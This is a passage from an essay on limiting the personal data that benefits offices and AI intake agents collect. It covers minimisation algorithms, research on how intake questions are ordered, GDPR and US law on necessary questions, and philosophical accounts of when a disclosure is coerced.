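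Finding the few facts a decision needs means looking at all of a person's facts, and if the office did that, it would already have collected everything. Minimum Exposure therefore runs on the applicant's side. She downloads the form with its rules, fills it in completely, and lets the software pick the smallest sufficient set of answers. She then checks, signs and sends the shortened form. Someone who doesn't qualify could find that out without sending anything. Because lenders often keep their scoring rules secret, the researchers suggest running those rules on secure hardware such as a smart card. Welfare rules are public law, so a benefits office would rarely need this.

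### Why the general problem is hard

For a single benefit with three alternatives, a computer finds the minimum data set by checking each alternative in turn. This is harder when one form serves many benefits. A fact revealed for one benefit may also prove another, so combining the shortest proof of each benefit may not give the shortest proof of them all. Twenty benefits with three alternatives each give about 3.5 billion combinations.

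Anciaux and colleagues showed that finding the smallest set of facts an applicant must reveal is, in general, NP-hard. No known method is guaranteed to find that set in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the form. A catalogue of optimisation problems at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, lists closely related problems, some of which are hard to solve even approximately. It also includes easier cases, such as when each benefit can be proved by either one of two facts. A known method for that case always finds a set no more than twice the minimum size.

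The researchers use heuristics, rules of thumb that find a good answer quickly but don't guarantee the best one. A simple one would repeatedly pick the fact that proves the most remaining benefits. Suppose age proves benefits 1, 2 and 3, rent proves 4, 5 and 6, and income proves 2, 3, 4 and 5. The heuristic picks income first because it proves four benefits, but then still needs age for benefit 1 and rent for benefit 6. It reveals three facts when age and rent would have been enough.

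The applicant loses some privacy through that mistake but none of her benefits, because the search ends only when it finds a set of data that proves her whole case. The team's 2012 paper, *Limiting Data Collection in Application Forms*, reports experiments in which such algorithms significantly reduced the data people handed over without changing the decisions.

The computational hardness probably matters less to a welfare office than it sounds. Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) examined 82 benefits and other public programmes in New York City in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*. They found that each programme depended on 1 to 18 facts about a household, with an average below five. A computer can try all 262,144 subsets of 18 facts in moments. Writing the rules down correctly is likely to take an office far more work than searching the subsets.

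### What a blank field reveals

An office can learn from what a shortened form leaves out. Suppose the 21-year-old's software sends only "income under $30,000" and "age below 25". An official who knows that the software always sends the shortest proof can work out that she has fewer than two dependants, because if she had two or more, it would have sent only that fact. He can also tell that she earns at least $10,000, because otherwise it would have sent only her income.

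One way to measure how much a form reveals is to count the kinds of people who could have sent it. The tax rule has three bands for income, two for age and two for number of dependants, which makes twelve profiles. The table assumes that the software sends the number of dependants whenever either that or a low income would be enough to decide the case.

| What the form contains | Profiles that fit the stated facts | Profiles left once the official considers the blanks |
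|---|---|---|
| Two or more dependants | 6 | 6 |
| Income under $10,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Income under $30,000, age below 25 | 4 | 1 |

The shortened form reveals as much about the 21-year-old as the full one, except for the exact figures. The software could protect her better by sometimes sending income and age for people who also had two dependants, but those people would then reveal an extra fact for her sake.

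Game theory, the mathematics of choices by people who anticipate one another, suits this problem because the applicant chooses what to reveal and the official reasons about her choice. Anciaux, Frittella and colleagues (2024), in *A new PET for Data Collection via Forms with Data Minimization*, used it to quantify the "privacy payoff" of a shortened form, which shows applicants what they gain by leaving something out. (A PET is a privacy-enhancing technology.) The applicant must still receive every service due to her. The paper also extends the method to any decision rule in classical logic, meaning one made of true-or-false statements joined by "and", "or" and "not".

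The researchers applied the algorithms to practical cases, and a companion paper, *Demo*, reports a practical and efficient solution for a real French welfare benefit. The system was still a prototype when co-author Nguyen presented *Data Collection via Forms with Data Minimization, Full Accuracy and Informed Consent* (2024) that August. These are laboratory results on real rules, and they don't show how applicants would cope with the software.

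### A question order for an agent

An AI agent doesn't know the applicant's facts at the start, so it cannot compute her minimum data set in advance. It can come close to that minimum by asking one question at a time, starting with the one most likely to settle the case, and stopping as soon as no remaining answer could change the result. Web forms already do a little of this. Code for America's *Creating Government Forms that Build Trust* recommends "gating" questions, which show a follow-up only to people it applies to.

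An agent could ask the questions for the tax reduction in two sensible orders. It could start with dependants, approve anyone who has two, ask the others about income, and ask about age only if the income is between $10,000 and $30,000. Or it could start with income, approve anyone under $10,000, ask people at $30,000 or above only about dependants, and ask people in between about age and then, if necessary, dependants. The table compares the two orders with the form for five applicants, three of whom qualify.

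| Income, age, dependants | Minimum data set | Questions on the form | Dependants first | Income first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000, 21, 1 (qualifies) | Income, age | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| $40,000, 35, 2 (qualifies) | Dependants | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| $8,000, 40, 0 (qualifies) | Income | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $40,000, 35, 0 (does not) | Income, dependants | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| $20,000, 35, 1 (does not) | All three | 3 | 3 | 3 |
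| Total | 9 facts | 15 | 11 | 10 |

Either order saves about a third of the questions and comes within two of the minimum. Which one is better depends on who applies. Suppose that 20% of applicants earn under $10,000, 40% earn between $10,000 and $30,000, and 40% earn more, that a fifth are under 25, and that income, age and number of dependants are unrelated. Starting with income takes 2.12 questions on average. Starting with dependants takes 1 + 1.4 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of applicants with two or more dependants, because everyone else must answer the income question and 40% of them must also answer the age question. Starting with dependants therefore takes fewer questions if more than a fifth of applicants have two or more dependants.

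Counting questions ignores that some are more intrusive than others. Train & Earn, a New York youth programme, accepts young people who are out of work and meet at least one of several other conditions, such as having been in foster care, being homeless or living in a household that gets food aid. Once an agent knows that an applicant has been in foster care, it has no reason to ask about food aid. Better still, it could read out the list and ask only whether any of the conditions applies. The office would need to know which one only when it verified the answer.

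Toles and colleagues built an agent, ProADA, that asks for facts only when the rules call for them. Before the conversation, a language model turns each programme's plain-English rules into a short computer program. The agent runs the program with no facts, and the program halts at the first fact it needs. A second model writes a question about that fact and converts the reply into a value the program accepts. The agent then reruns the program, repeating the process until the program returns a result. ProADA asks about facts in the order the program reaches them and doesn't look for the best order.

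The researchers tested ProADA on applicants played by a language model. They scored each agent by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an agent misses eligible people or judges ineligible people eligible. ProADA scored 55.6 and asked an average of 16.5 questions. The best agent that relied on a language model's own judgement scored 42.2 and asked an average of 23.7. Random guessing scored 36.3.

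A score of 55.6 is still poor. Even in the sample that resembled the city's population, ProADA missed a third of the cases where a household was eligible. One of the researchers, doing the agent's task by hand, got 89.7% of 39 cases right. Current models would probably write more accurate programs than the 2024 models used, but a short interview is not useful if it ends in the wrong answer.

ProADA also had no way to continue when an applicant gave an unexpected answer such as "I don't know". Many real applicants won't know last year's income to the dollar. An agent should leave that fact open, try the other alternatives, and pass the case to a person if none settles it. Otherwise an honest "I don't know" would have the same effect as the missing documents in Indiana.

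### Discretion and amounts

The method works less well for rules that leave room for judgement. A hardship fund might pay wherever a refusal would be "unreasonable", and nobody can list in advance every fact that could make a refusal unreasonable. An agent can still check the fixed conditions first, so that people who qualify on those alone never have to describe an illness or a debt. It should then explain what the official may take into account and let the applicant decide what to disclose. The drawback of asking so little is that an applicant who doesn't realise her eviction notice matters will not mention it.

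Many benefit decisions also set an amount. If every fact changes that amount, every fact belongs in the minimum data set, because leaving one out would mean paying the wrong sum. But most formulas have caps and bands that make some exact figures unnecessary. If an allowance covers rent up to $800 a month, a tenant who pays $1,400 has to prove only that her rent is at least $800. An agent can also establish that a person qualifies before asking for the facts that set the amount.

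### Fraud checks

Agencies use some facts to catch lies rather than to decide eligibility. An agent that stops asking questions once it has enough to decide may be unable to compare a household's costs with its income, as a SNAP interviewer does. An applicant who knows the rule also knows which single fact to lie about.

The risk that applicants lie is a good reason to check the decisive fact properly, but a weak reason to collect everything else. If a case depends on whether the applicant has two dependants, birth records can settle it, while three months of bank statements cannot. Checking also takes staff time, so an office that collects fewer facts can check each one more carefully. It can investigate a random sample of approved cases in more depth, which would deter lying without subjecting every applicant to the same scrutiny. If an applicant's answer contradicts the agency's records,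 the agency has a specific reason to ask for more.

Documents can cause over-collection even when the question is narrow. A private university in Hungary asked applicants for accommodation-related scholarships for medical documents, which often held sensitive details irrelevant to eligibility. The university let students black out unnecessary details and restricted which staff could see the files. The country's data protection authority, applying the legal duty of minimisation, held that such measures don't fix over-collection, according to Fox Rothschild's *Data Minimization Under Scrutiny* (2026). An agent that accepts any photograph or file will have the same problem many times a day. It could instead ask for a doctor's one-line certificate and reject a full medical record before storing it.

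### People who qualify for several programmes

Programmes share many of their conditions. Of the 82 in New York, 53 depend on age, so an agent that covers several of them can ask once and reuse the answer. Toles and colleagues list "Is your total annual income below $69,900?" among the needlessly specific questions that agents asked, because the actual figure would also have served other programmes. But the narrow question is more private for somebody who wants only one programme. If she also wanted the tax reduction, the agent could settle both cases without an exact figure by offering her four income bands, divided at $10,000, $30,000 and $69,900.

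The more programmes an agent covers, the more questions it can justify asking, and one that screened for all 82 could justify nearly any question. Letting applicants choose the programmes would limit the questions, but people often don't know what they could get. An agent could start with facts that are widely useful and not very sensitive, such as age and household size, then name the programmes that might fit and ask for further details only for the ones the applicant picks.

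Someone may also qualify for the same benefit in two ways. A woman who earns $8,000 and has two dependants can prove her claim to the tax reduction with either fact. Both options reveal one fact, so counting facts gives no reason to prefer either. She may care a great deal which one she reveals, so the agent should let her choose.

### Asking the person or looking it up

Databases can spare applicants questions, as in Nebraska's Medicaid scheme, but a lookup also removes the applicant's chance to hold something back.

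*Data Minimisation* describes a less obvious problem, using the example of a lender that gets a person's credit history from the central bank and her tax category from the tax office. Neither source knows what the other will send, so each sends whatever might affect the decision, even if the other's data has already settled it.

The tax reduction works the same way. Suppose the tax office holds incomes and a population register holds ages and dependants. For the 35-year-old with two dependants, the register can leave out his age, because two dependants are enough at any age. The tax office cannot leave out his income band, because it doesn't know about the dependants. If an agent queried the register first and stopped there, the tax office would send nothing.

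The order of lookups therefore matters as much as the order of questions, and each lookup should return only the answer needed, such as whether income is under $30,000, and not the tax return. Lookups make sense for facts the government already has reliable records of, as long as the applicant can see the result and correct it before it affects the decision. The averaged wages in Michigan and Australia also came from official records, and the people affected had to disprove them. For recent changes, such as a lost job or a partner who has moved out, the applicant is usually a better source than any database.

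### When a model judges the case

When a trained model scores the applicant instead of a written rule, an agent can still tell when to stop asking questions, as long as the model is simple enough to analyse. *Data Minimization at Inference Time* (Tran and Fioretto, 2023) gives the example of a loan model. It takes the applicant's job score, subtracts half the location score, adds half the income score, and approves the loan if the total is zero or more. Every score lies between −1 and 1.

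An applicant with a job score of 1 needs to reveal nothing else, because location and income together can lower the total by at most 1. If her job score is −0.9, the result is still open, since the total could be anything from −1.9 to 0.1. If her location score is then 1, the total falls to −1.4, and even the highest income could only raise it to −0.9, so the lender can refuse the loan without asking what she earns.

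One algorithm picks the fact expected to reduce uncertainty about the result the most, and stops when the remaining facts cannot change the result. In laboratory tests, people could reveal as little as 10% of their information with no loss of accuracy. Earlier, in 2015, *Limiting Data Exposure in Multi-Label Classification Processes* adapted Minimum Exposure to classifier decisions.

Tran and Fioretto's method also lets the deployer accept a small chance that the hidden facts would have changed the outcome, which shortens the process further. For public benefits that chance should be zero. Otherwise the system fills the gaps with what similar people usually earn or own, a subtler version of Australia's averaging.

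A language model that reads a whole case and gives a verdict has no such stopping test, because there is no list of alternatives to check off and nobody can compute whether the next fact would change the verdict. In Toles and colleagues' test, some agents that relied on a language model's judgement declared themselves ready before they had the facts they needed. Llama 3.1 70B often kept asking until it reached the limit, and averaged 62 questions per conversation.

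Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how much personal detail a prompt must contain for a language model to answer it well. They took several hundred prompts that contained personal details, some from real chats and others from medical and legal exam questions. Each detail could be deleted, made vaguer ("a city in the U.S." for "New York") or kept. They began with the most heavily censored version and restored details step by step until the model's answer was as good as with the full text. On the real chats, 85.7% of the details could be deleted for GPT-5, and only 5.7% had to be kept unchanged. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, only 19.3% could be deleted.

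These figures overstate what a benefits agent could leave out. Many of the deleted details were names and places that had little to do with the request, whereas eligibility decisions depend on income and household size. The method also needs the complete prompt before it can find the minimum information required. It could therefore shorten a completed application on the applicant's own device, as Minimum Exposure does, but an agent could not use it to decide what to ask next.

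When the models had to predict, without the search, which details were necessary, most of their predictions kept more than the minimum. The models tended to make a detail vaguer when they could have deleted it, which protected people less. Other models that tried to recover the original details from the remaining text succeeded for 6 to 15% of the vaguer ones, depending on the data set, and for 3 to 8% of the deleted ones. These results don't show whether agents over-collect in actual conversations, but an instruction to "ask only for what you need" relies on a judgement that these models made badly.

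A deployer can avoid most of this by limiting what the language model does. The model words the questions and turns the replies into facts, while a program written from the law determines which facts are still missing and when to stop asking. A mistake in that program would affect every applicant in the same way, but lawyers and caseworkers can read it and test it on sample cases before anyone applies. If the language model judges the case, the minimum data set depends on the model, so an agency that switched to a cheaper one might have to ask people for more even though the law had not changed.

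## What does the law allow a service to ask?

European law comes close to limiting services to the minimum data set. The United States has no such general rule. Each of its limits covers only one programme, one type of number or one level of government, so a question that a state may not insist on in Medicaid could be lawful elsewhere. Lawmakers and officials wrote all of these rules with forms and human interviewers in mind.

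### The European test of necessity

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both companies and public bodies. Under Article 5(1)(c), personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purposes they are used for. Under Article 6, every use also needs one of six legal grounds: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of whoever holds the data. Every ground except consent applies only if the use is necessary.

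A benefits office usually relies on a legal obligation or a public task as its ground for processing personal data. Article 6 of the GDPR bars public authorities from using legitimate interests, the most flexible ground, for their official tasks, and consent means little when the applicant cannot realistically refuse. The EU's AI Act adds duties on testing and oversight, but data protection law still largely determines which questions a service may ask.

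The leading decision on necessity is *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), SNCF Connect* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, made customers tick "Monsieur" or "Madame" to buy a ticket. An association called Mousse complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The CNIL closed the complaint in 2021, reasoning that the company needed the title to carry out its contract and that using titles was normal in business and official letters. Mousse took the matter to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

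The Court started from the purpose of the contract, which was a train journey. Data are not necessary just because they are useful or because the contract mentions them. The company must show that the main object of the contract could not be achieved without them. SNCF Connect could greet everyone in neutral terms, and seemed to do so already. A passenger who ticked the wrong box would still have travelled.

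SNCF Connect also argued that some night trains have carriages reserved for one gender, and that staff who help disabled passengers may need to know a passenger's gender. The Court held that this could not justify asking every customer, because the company could limit the question to people who booked a night train or asked for help.

France and the company also argued that the GDPR should respect national customs of politeness. The Court replied that neither custom nor a customer's right to object afterwards counts when judging necessity. Thomas Helbing, a German lawyer, concludes in his commentary *CJEU, judgment of 9 January 2025, C-394/23, Mousse* that a company cannot defend an unnecessary question by pointing out that people can later stop the use of their answers.

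The night-train point matters most for intake. An agent can ask its questions in stages, so a deployer whose agent asks everyone every question would struggle to justify them all as necessary.

The Court ruled only on contracts and legitimate interests, and a benefits office relies on neither. But it described the test as covering every ground except consent, including public tasks. According to the English text in *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment*, published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, a use of data fails the test if its aim "could reasonably be achieved just as effectively by other means" that intrude less on people's rights. Applying the test to a benefits office would extend the ruling only slightly, although a court would read it together with the national law that defines the office's task.

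### One intake question under the test

Suppose a city pays a housing allowance that depends on the rent, the number of people in the home and their combined income. Its agent asks each applicant, "Are you single, married, divorced or widowed?"

The office asks about marital status to calculate the allowance. A partner's income counts whether or not the couple is married, so the office needs to know only whether a partner lives in the home. The question about marital status therefore fails the test, because asking about a partner in the home works just as well and does not require the applicant to mention a divorce or a death.

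The office might answer that marriage matters for people who have left a spouse but still own part of the family home. Then the agent can ask about marriage once an applicant says she part-owns a property. It makes no difference that official forms have always asked for marital status, or that she could have the answer deleted later. Using the answer for research into family poverty as well would be a separate purpose and need its own legal ground.

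The GDPR also requires the office to tell her the purpose and legal ground when it collects the data. This is harder with an agent than with a form. A general notice at the start covers the questions the office foresaw, but if the agent improvises a question about her ex-husband, someone must already have given it a true reason for asking that it can tell her.

The GDPR also suits agents because its test applies to the data requested, not the wording of the request, so an agent gains nothing by rephrasing a question. The test is weaker when the purpose of collecting the data is broad. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, note that companies tend to define purposes broadly, for example as "improving services", and that agents make minimisation harder because they work from the meaning of a request instead of fixed fields. The paper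 is about agents that act for users, but a benefits agent told to "assess the household's circumstances" raises the same difficulty, since almost any question would fit that purpose.

Public bodies have less freedom than companies to choose their purposes for collecting personal data. In April 2025 a court in Nantes suspended a French government memo on collecting information about legally resident foreigners because the collection lacked legal authorisation. The Conseil d'État rejected the interior minister's appeal, holding that only a ministerial order issued after consulting the CNIL could create such a system.

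### What a state may require from a Medicaid applicant

The closest American counterpart is a federal regulation on Medicaid applications, § 435.907 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A state may require only information needed to decide eligibility or "for a purpose directly connected to the administration of the State plan", the document that sets out how the state runs Medicaid. It may request, but not require, information that would show whether the applicant qualifies for other benefits.

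The law may allow a service to ask a question but not to require an answer. Rent has no bearing on most Medicaid decisions but matters for food aid. An agent that handles both programmes may ask a Medicaid applicant for her rent, but it may not hold up her Medicaid application until she answers. A form can mark the question as optional, but in a conversation, an official-sounding agent's questions all seem compulsory unless it tells her which ones she can skip.

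The regulation also requires states to accept applications online, by telephone, by post and in person, so a state cannot make a chat agent the only way to apply. But its wording would still allow an AI agent to answer the telephone.

The limits on information remained in force after the latest amendments to the regulation in June 2026. A neighbouring provision bars states from requiring an in-person interview from people who qualify through the tax-based income measure that Medicaid uses for most families, but it now expires on 1 October 2034, when the federal Medicaid agency, CMS, is due to replace it with another policy. Its wording does not stop a state from requiring a telephone interview with an agent. Hospitals and insurers must also follow a separate "minimum necessary" standard under HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

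### Relatives who are not applying

A mother without legal status may apply for Medicaid for a child who is a US citizen. The state has to establish the child's citizenship, but it may not demand the mother's status or refuse the child because she won't disclose it. *Policy Guidance Regarding Inquiries into Citizenship, Immigration Status and Social Security Numbers* (2000), issued by the Department of Health and Human Services and the Food and Nutrition Service, explains this rule and similar ones for other programmes, including TANF.

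Many states were asking everyone in the household for their immigration status and Social Security number, and families feared that the answers would reach the immigration authorities. The federal government had made a similar mistake in its model application of January 1998, which asked for every family member's Social Security number. The agency now called CMS later had to tell states that only applicants and recipients must give one.

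The rules differ between programmes, which is a trap for an agent that handles several at once:

- In Medicaid, only the people who would receive the coverage have to disclose their status and number.
- In SNAP, the household applies as a unit, but a state may let a member declare early on that he is not applying. He then keeps his status and number to himself, and the others can still receive food aid. He must still report his income and savings, because they affect the amount.
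- In TANF, the whole family normally has to disclose, unless the state lets some members leave themselves out.
- In emergency Medicaid, which covers urgent treatment for people whose status rules out ordinary coverage, the state may not insist even on the applicant's own status or number.

The timing of questions also matters. The Department of Agriculture's later guidance for SNAP, USDA (2011), tells states to explain these rules before they ask about opting out, Social Security numbers or immigration status, so that people can decide how to proceed. An agent that opens with "Tell me about everyone who lives with you" may hear about an uncle's expired visa before it has explained that the service doesn't need this information.

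States worried that the limits would weaken their fraud checks. HHS answered that states could verify a relative's income without a Social Security number, and that most people gave the number when the state explained its use and said it was voluntary.

HHS still publishes the guidance as final, but the covering letter, the *Triagency Letter*, carries a notice that such documents do not have the force of law by themselves. The binding requirements are in the underlying statutes, chiefly the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act.

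### The Privacy Act: reasons, refusals and Social Security numbers

The Privacy Act of 1974 contains two sets of duties that are easy to confuse because they bind different bodies.

The Privacy Act applies to federal agencies, such as the Social Security Administration, and to contractors that run record systems for them. Under subsection (e), an agency may keep only information about a person that is relevant and necessary to a purpose that a statute or presidential order requires. When it asks someone for information for its records, it must state its legal authority for asking, whether they have to answer, what it will mainly use the answer for, whom it may routinely share it with, and what will happen if they don't answer. This notice must appear on the form or on a separate sheet that the person can keep. Subsection (e) does not cover state welfare offices.

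The other set, in section 7, covers Social Security numbers and binds federal, state and local agencies. They may not deny anyone a right or benefit for refusing to give the number unless a federal statute requires it or the agency was already demanding it under a law or regulation for a record system that existed before 1975. An agency that asks for the number must tell the person whether giving it is voluntary, what authority the agency has to ask, and how it will use the number.

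The statutory exception covers most welfare applicants. Section 1137 of the Social Security Act requires states to collect Social Security numbers from applicants for Medicaid, TANF or SNAP. Under its Medicaid policy, the State of Wyoming (2014) denies applicants who provide neither a number nor proof that they have applied for one, with exceptions such as emergency care, newborns and established religious objections. A separate Medicaid regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, requires states to help applicants who have no number apply for one.

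An agent can easily meet the notice duties by reading a fixed text before it asks for the number. It should not write that text itself, because if it calls a voluntary disclosure "required", the agency has broken the law.

### Approval before asking: the Paperwork Reduction Act

*Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that implements the Paperwork Reduction Act, requires federal agencies to invite public comment and get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, before putting identical questions to ten or more people within twelve months. OMB considers whether the agency will really use the answers.

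An approved set of questions receives a control number. The agency must display the number and tell people that they need not respond if it isn't shown. For example, the *Paperwork Reduction Act statement* on USA.gov, the federal government's information site, lists control number 3090-0297 for the site's feedback surveys and an estimated time of three minutes per survey.

If the number or the notice is missing, the agency may not penalise anyone for failing to respond, and denying a benefit counts as a penalty. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1320.6 Public protection* explains how this applies to benefits. Suppose a federal agency requires applicants to prove their income on an unapproved form, and one applicant doesn't fill it in. The agency may not reject him for that alone. He must still meet the income condition, but the agency must let him prove it in any other reasonable way, such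 as with a payslip. If OMB has disapproved the whole set of questions, the agency may not ask for further proof of that condition and must grant the benefit to anyone who otherwise qualifies. The applicant can raise this defence at any point in the agency's process or in court.

This protection is strong, but it often does not cover the offices where most people apply. The Act binds federal agencies, and it covers a state's questions only when a federal agency "conducts or sponsors" them. When a state spends federal grant money, its questions meet that test only if the federal agency specifically requested them or the grant terms require the agency to approve them. The Act may well not cover questions that a state adds on its own to an intake agent for SNAP or Medicaid.

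| Rule | Who is bound | What they may require | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 5 and 6 | Public and private bodies that handle personal data under EU law | Only data necessary for a stated purpose, on a legal ground | The GDPR does not guarantee the service; the applicant can complain to the regulator or go to court |
| Medicaid, § 435.907(e) | State Medicaid agencies | Facts needed for eligibility or directly connected with running the plan | The state may deny over a necessary fact, but not over an optional one |
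| 2000 guidance on relatives | States running Medicaid, children's health insurance, TANF and SNAP | Status and, in most cases, Social Security numbers of applicants; relatives' finances where they affect the benefit | Relatives who are not applying can stay silent on status without costing applicants their benefits; in TANF this depends on state policy |
| Privacy Act, subsection (e) | Federal agencies | Relevant and necessary information, with a notice | The agency must state the consequences in advance |
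| Privacy Act, section 7 | Federal, state and local agencies | A Social Security number, if a federal statute or a pre-1975 system requires it | Otherwise no loss of any right or benefit |
| Paperwork Reduction Act | Federal agencies and those collecting for them | Approved questions with a control number | No penalty if the questions lack approval; the agency must accept other reasonable proof |

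### Questions that an agent composes on the spot

The Medicaid rule limits what information a service may ask for, and the Social Security number rule limits requests for one particular fact, so both apply however an AI agent phrases its questions. The Paperwork Reduction Act fits AI agents less well because its approval requirement applies to identical questions, and an agent may word its questions differently each time.

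The regulation covers oral questions, telephone requests, interview guides and automated collection, so an agency can't avoid the Act by replacing a form with a conversation. But the regulation exempts "nonstandardized follow-up questions designed to clarify responses to approved collections of information". For example, if an approved form asks for monthly income and the applicant says "about $900", the agent may ask whether that is before or after tax.

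Beyond that, the answers are inference. If the agent goes on to ask whether the applicant's sister helps her with money, the exemption for clarifying questions probably does not cover it, because the question starts a new subject. If the agency's instructions lead the agent to ask about relatives whenever someone's costs exceed her income, it will soon have asked ten people, which should be enough for the agency to need approval. If the model generated the question for this applicant alone, the agency could claim the separate exemption for requests addressed to a single person.

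The regulation's definition gives good grounds to require approval under the Act even when an agent words every question afresh. It covers identical reporting requirements as well as identical questions, and it includes the plan or instrument behind them. The instructions that tell an agent which facts to find out look very much like an interview guide. On this reading, the agency would submit those instructions to OMB, with a list of the facts the agent may seek. An agency could argue that such an agent never asks identical questions and so never needs approval, but that would leave the Act with little effect. The regulation dates from 1995, however, and does not address software that writes its own questions.

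OMB can already approve some collections before an agency has settled every question. The Niskanen Center (2025), a think tank, counts these "generic" collections among the Act's existing flexibilities. They suit cases in which the agency can explain in advance why it needs the information but not exactly what each questionnaire will contain, which is roughly the position of a deployer of an AI agent. But agencies mostly use them for voluntary, undemanding collections such as customer surveys, and OMB would have reason to scrutinize questions that decide whether someone gets a benefit more closely.

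OMB approval of an agent's questions would not help an applicant recognize an unapproved one. On a paper form, she can see which questions the control number covers, but if an agent displays the number on its first screen, she cannot tell whether OMB approved the ninth question or the model made it up.

### Weak enforcement

Mousse won after more than four years. Conseil d'État's *Association Mousse* (2025) annulled the CNIL's decision on 31 July 2025 and held that an optional field would have been enough. The French court did not fine SNCF Connect or order it to change anything, and left the CNIL to decide whether to act. The company told the court that it would stop collecting titles completely by November 2025. In the meantime, everyone who needed a ticket from the site had to select a title. The CNIL, which is responsible for enforcing data minimisation, had sided with the company on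 a question far easier to judge than most questions about a family's finances.

American applicants depend even more on others to enforce the rules. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court held that people suing the federal government under the Privacy Act cannot recover damages for emotional distress, which is often the main harm from an intrusive question. The 2000 guidance warned states that questions about relatives' status could amount to national-origin discrimination if they deterred eligible immigrant families. The following year, in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, the Supreme Court ruled that individuals cannot sue under the federal rules against such discrimination when it is unintended. That left enforcement to federal agencies, and a presidential order in April 2025 directed them to give these cases low priority.

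The Paperwork Reduction Act protects only people who know about it. Somebody applying for a benefit is unlikely to look for a control number, and very unlikely to risk her income by refusing to answer because it is missing. The Niskanen Center finds that OMB's reviews under the Act can greatly reduce unnecessary burden but are useful for only a small fraction of collections. It also finds that the delays lead agencies to postpone or abandon research that would improve policy. It proposes letting OMB waive review for some collections and concentrate on the ones that matter. Intake agents would be good candidates for closer review.

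### Broad readings of "necessary"

The Medicaid rule also permits questions "directly connected" with running the programme, even if they do not affect eligibility. A separate Medicaid regulation, on when states may disclose applicants' data, lists investigations and prosecutions among the purposes directly related to running the plan. If a state read the limit on questions in the same way, it could defend a request for three months of bank statements as a fraud check.

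The state would only have to show a direct connection, but under the EU test the deployer must also consider whether something less intrusive would work as well. A European office could still argue that a landlord's letter is less effective than a bank statement because it is easier to forge. A court could test that claim if the office had figures on forged letters, so a deployer should collect such evidence before relying on the argument.

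### When the legislature demands the proof

Each of these tests measures a question against a purpose, and legislatures set the purposes. Before Congress passed the Medicaid work requirement in 2025, an applicant's working hours were irrelevant to eligibility in most states, so those states could not have required applicants to report them for that purpose. The requirement makes that information necessary, along with evidence of illness from anyone who claims a health exemption, even though the wording of the limit on questions did not have to change.

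The Paperwork Reduction Act also does not protect people from penalties for ignoring a demand that a statute itself imposes, such as the duty to file a tax return. An applicant might argue that a work-reporting form goes beyond what Congress required, but she could not use the form's missing control number to avoid the statutory requirement itself.

European courts can also ask whether a demand made by the legislature itself is necessary. In a 2021 judgment cited in *Mousse*, the CJEU ruled against a Latvian law that gave the public access to drivers' penalty points, because Latvia had not shown that the access was necessary for road safety. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits law that required every applicant to hand over full bank records when a narrower check would catch the same fraud. But someone would have to bring the case, and the people best placed to do so would be waiting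 for a decision on their benefits.

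## When is a disclosure coerced?

A person who needs food, medical care or permission to stay in a country rarely has a realistic choice but to answer questions from the office in charge. Nobody will arrest her for refusing, but she will probably go without what she needs. Judges have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether people who answer under these conditions do so voluntarily.

Pressure alone does not make a demand coercive. An electricity company that cuts off customers who don't pay leaves them little choice, but few people would call an ordinary bill coercion. Many philosophical accounts of what else coercion requires depend on what the person could expect before the demand.

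### Threats, offers and the baseline

The philosopher Robert Nozick set the terms of the modern debate about coercion in a 1969 essay. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his account, one party coerces another when it wants to stop her from doing something, credibly tells her that it will make doing it worse for her, and she refrains partly to avoid that consequence. A benefits office can meet all these conditions. It wants to stop an applicant from withholding her bank statements and credibly tells her that it will close her case if she does, so she sends them.

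A shop also gives customers goods only if they pay. Most writers since Nozick have held that threats coerce and offers do not. They tell the two apart by comparing what happens if the person refuses with a baseline, the situation she would have been in without the proposal. Refusing a robber gets her hurt, which is worse than if they had never met, while refusing a travel agent only leaves her without a holiday she would not have had anyway.

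The applicant would rather hand over her statements and get food aid than keep them and go without. Whether withholding the aid is a threat depends on whether the baseline includes food aid.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave. Where the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one that the person receiving the proposal would prefer.

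The same problem arises if a benefits office has been demanding bank statements for twenty years. People who refuse usually get nothing, so on the first reading the demand could never be a threat, even if the statements served no purpose.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses what ought to happen as the baseline and sets two conditions. A proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave the person worse off than she ought to be, often because the consequence would violate her rights, and if she has no reasonable choice except to give in. The second condition excludes threats that are wrongful but trivial.

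### What the office already owes

If an applicant's payslip already shows that she legally qualifies for food aid, she ought to receive it. An office that holds up her case until she provides three months of bank statements is threatening to leave her worse off than she ought to be, and with a hungry family, she has no reasonable way to refuse. This meets both of Wertheimer's conditions for coercion.

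The office may still insist on the payslip. Without it, nobody can tell whether she qualifies, and the law doesn't entitle people to food aid if they decline to show that they qualify. So whether asking for a fact is a threat depends partly on whether the office needs it.

A private foundation that gives out fifty discretionary emergency grants a year owes none of them to anyone. If it asks an applicant for bank statements and she refuses, she is no worse off than before, so the request is an offer rather than coercion. A public hardship fund falls between a discretionary grant and an entitlement. It may not owe her the money, but it owes her fair consideration, and an official who refused to look at her application until she named her religion would be denying her that.

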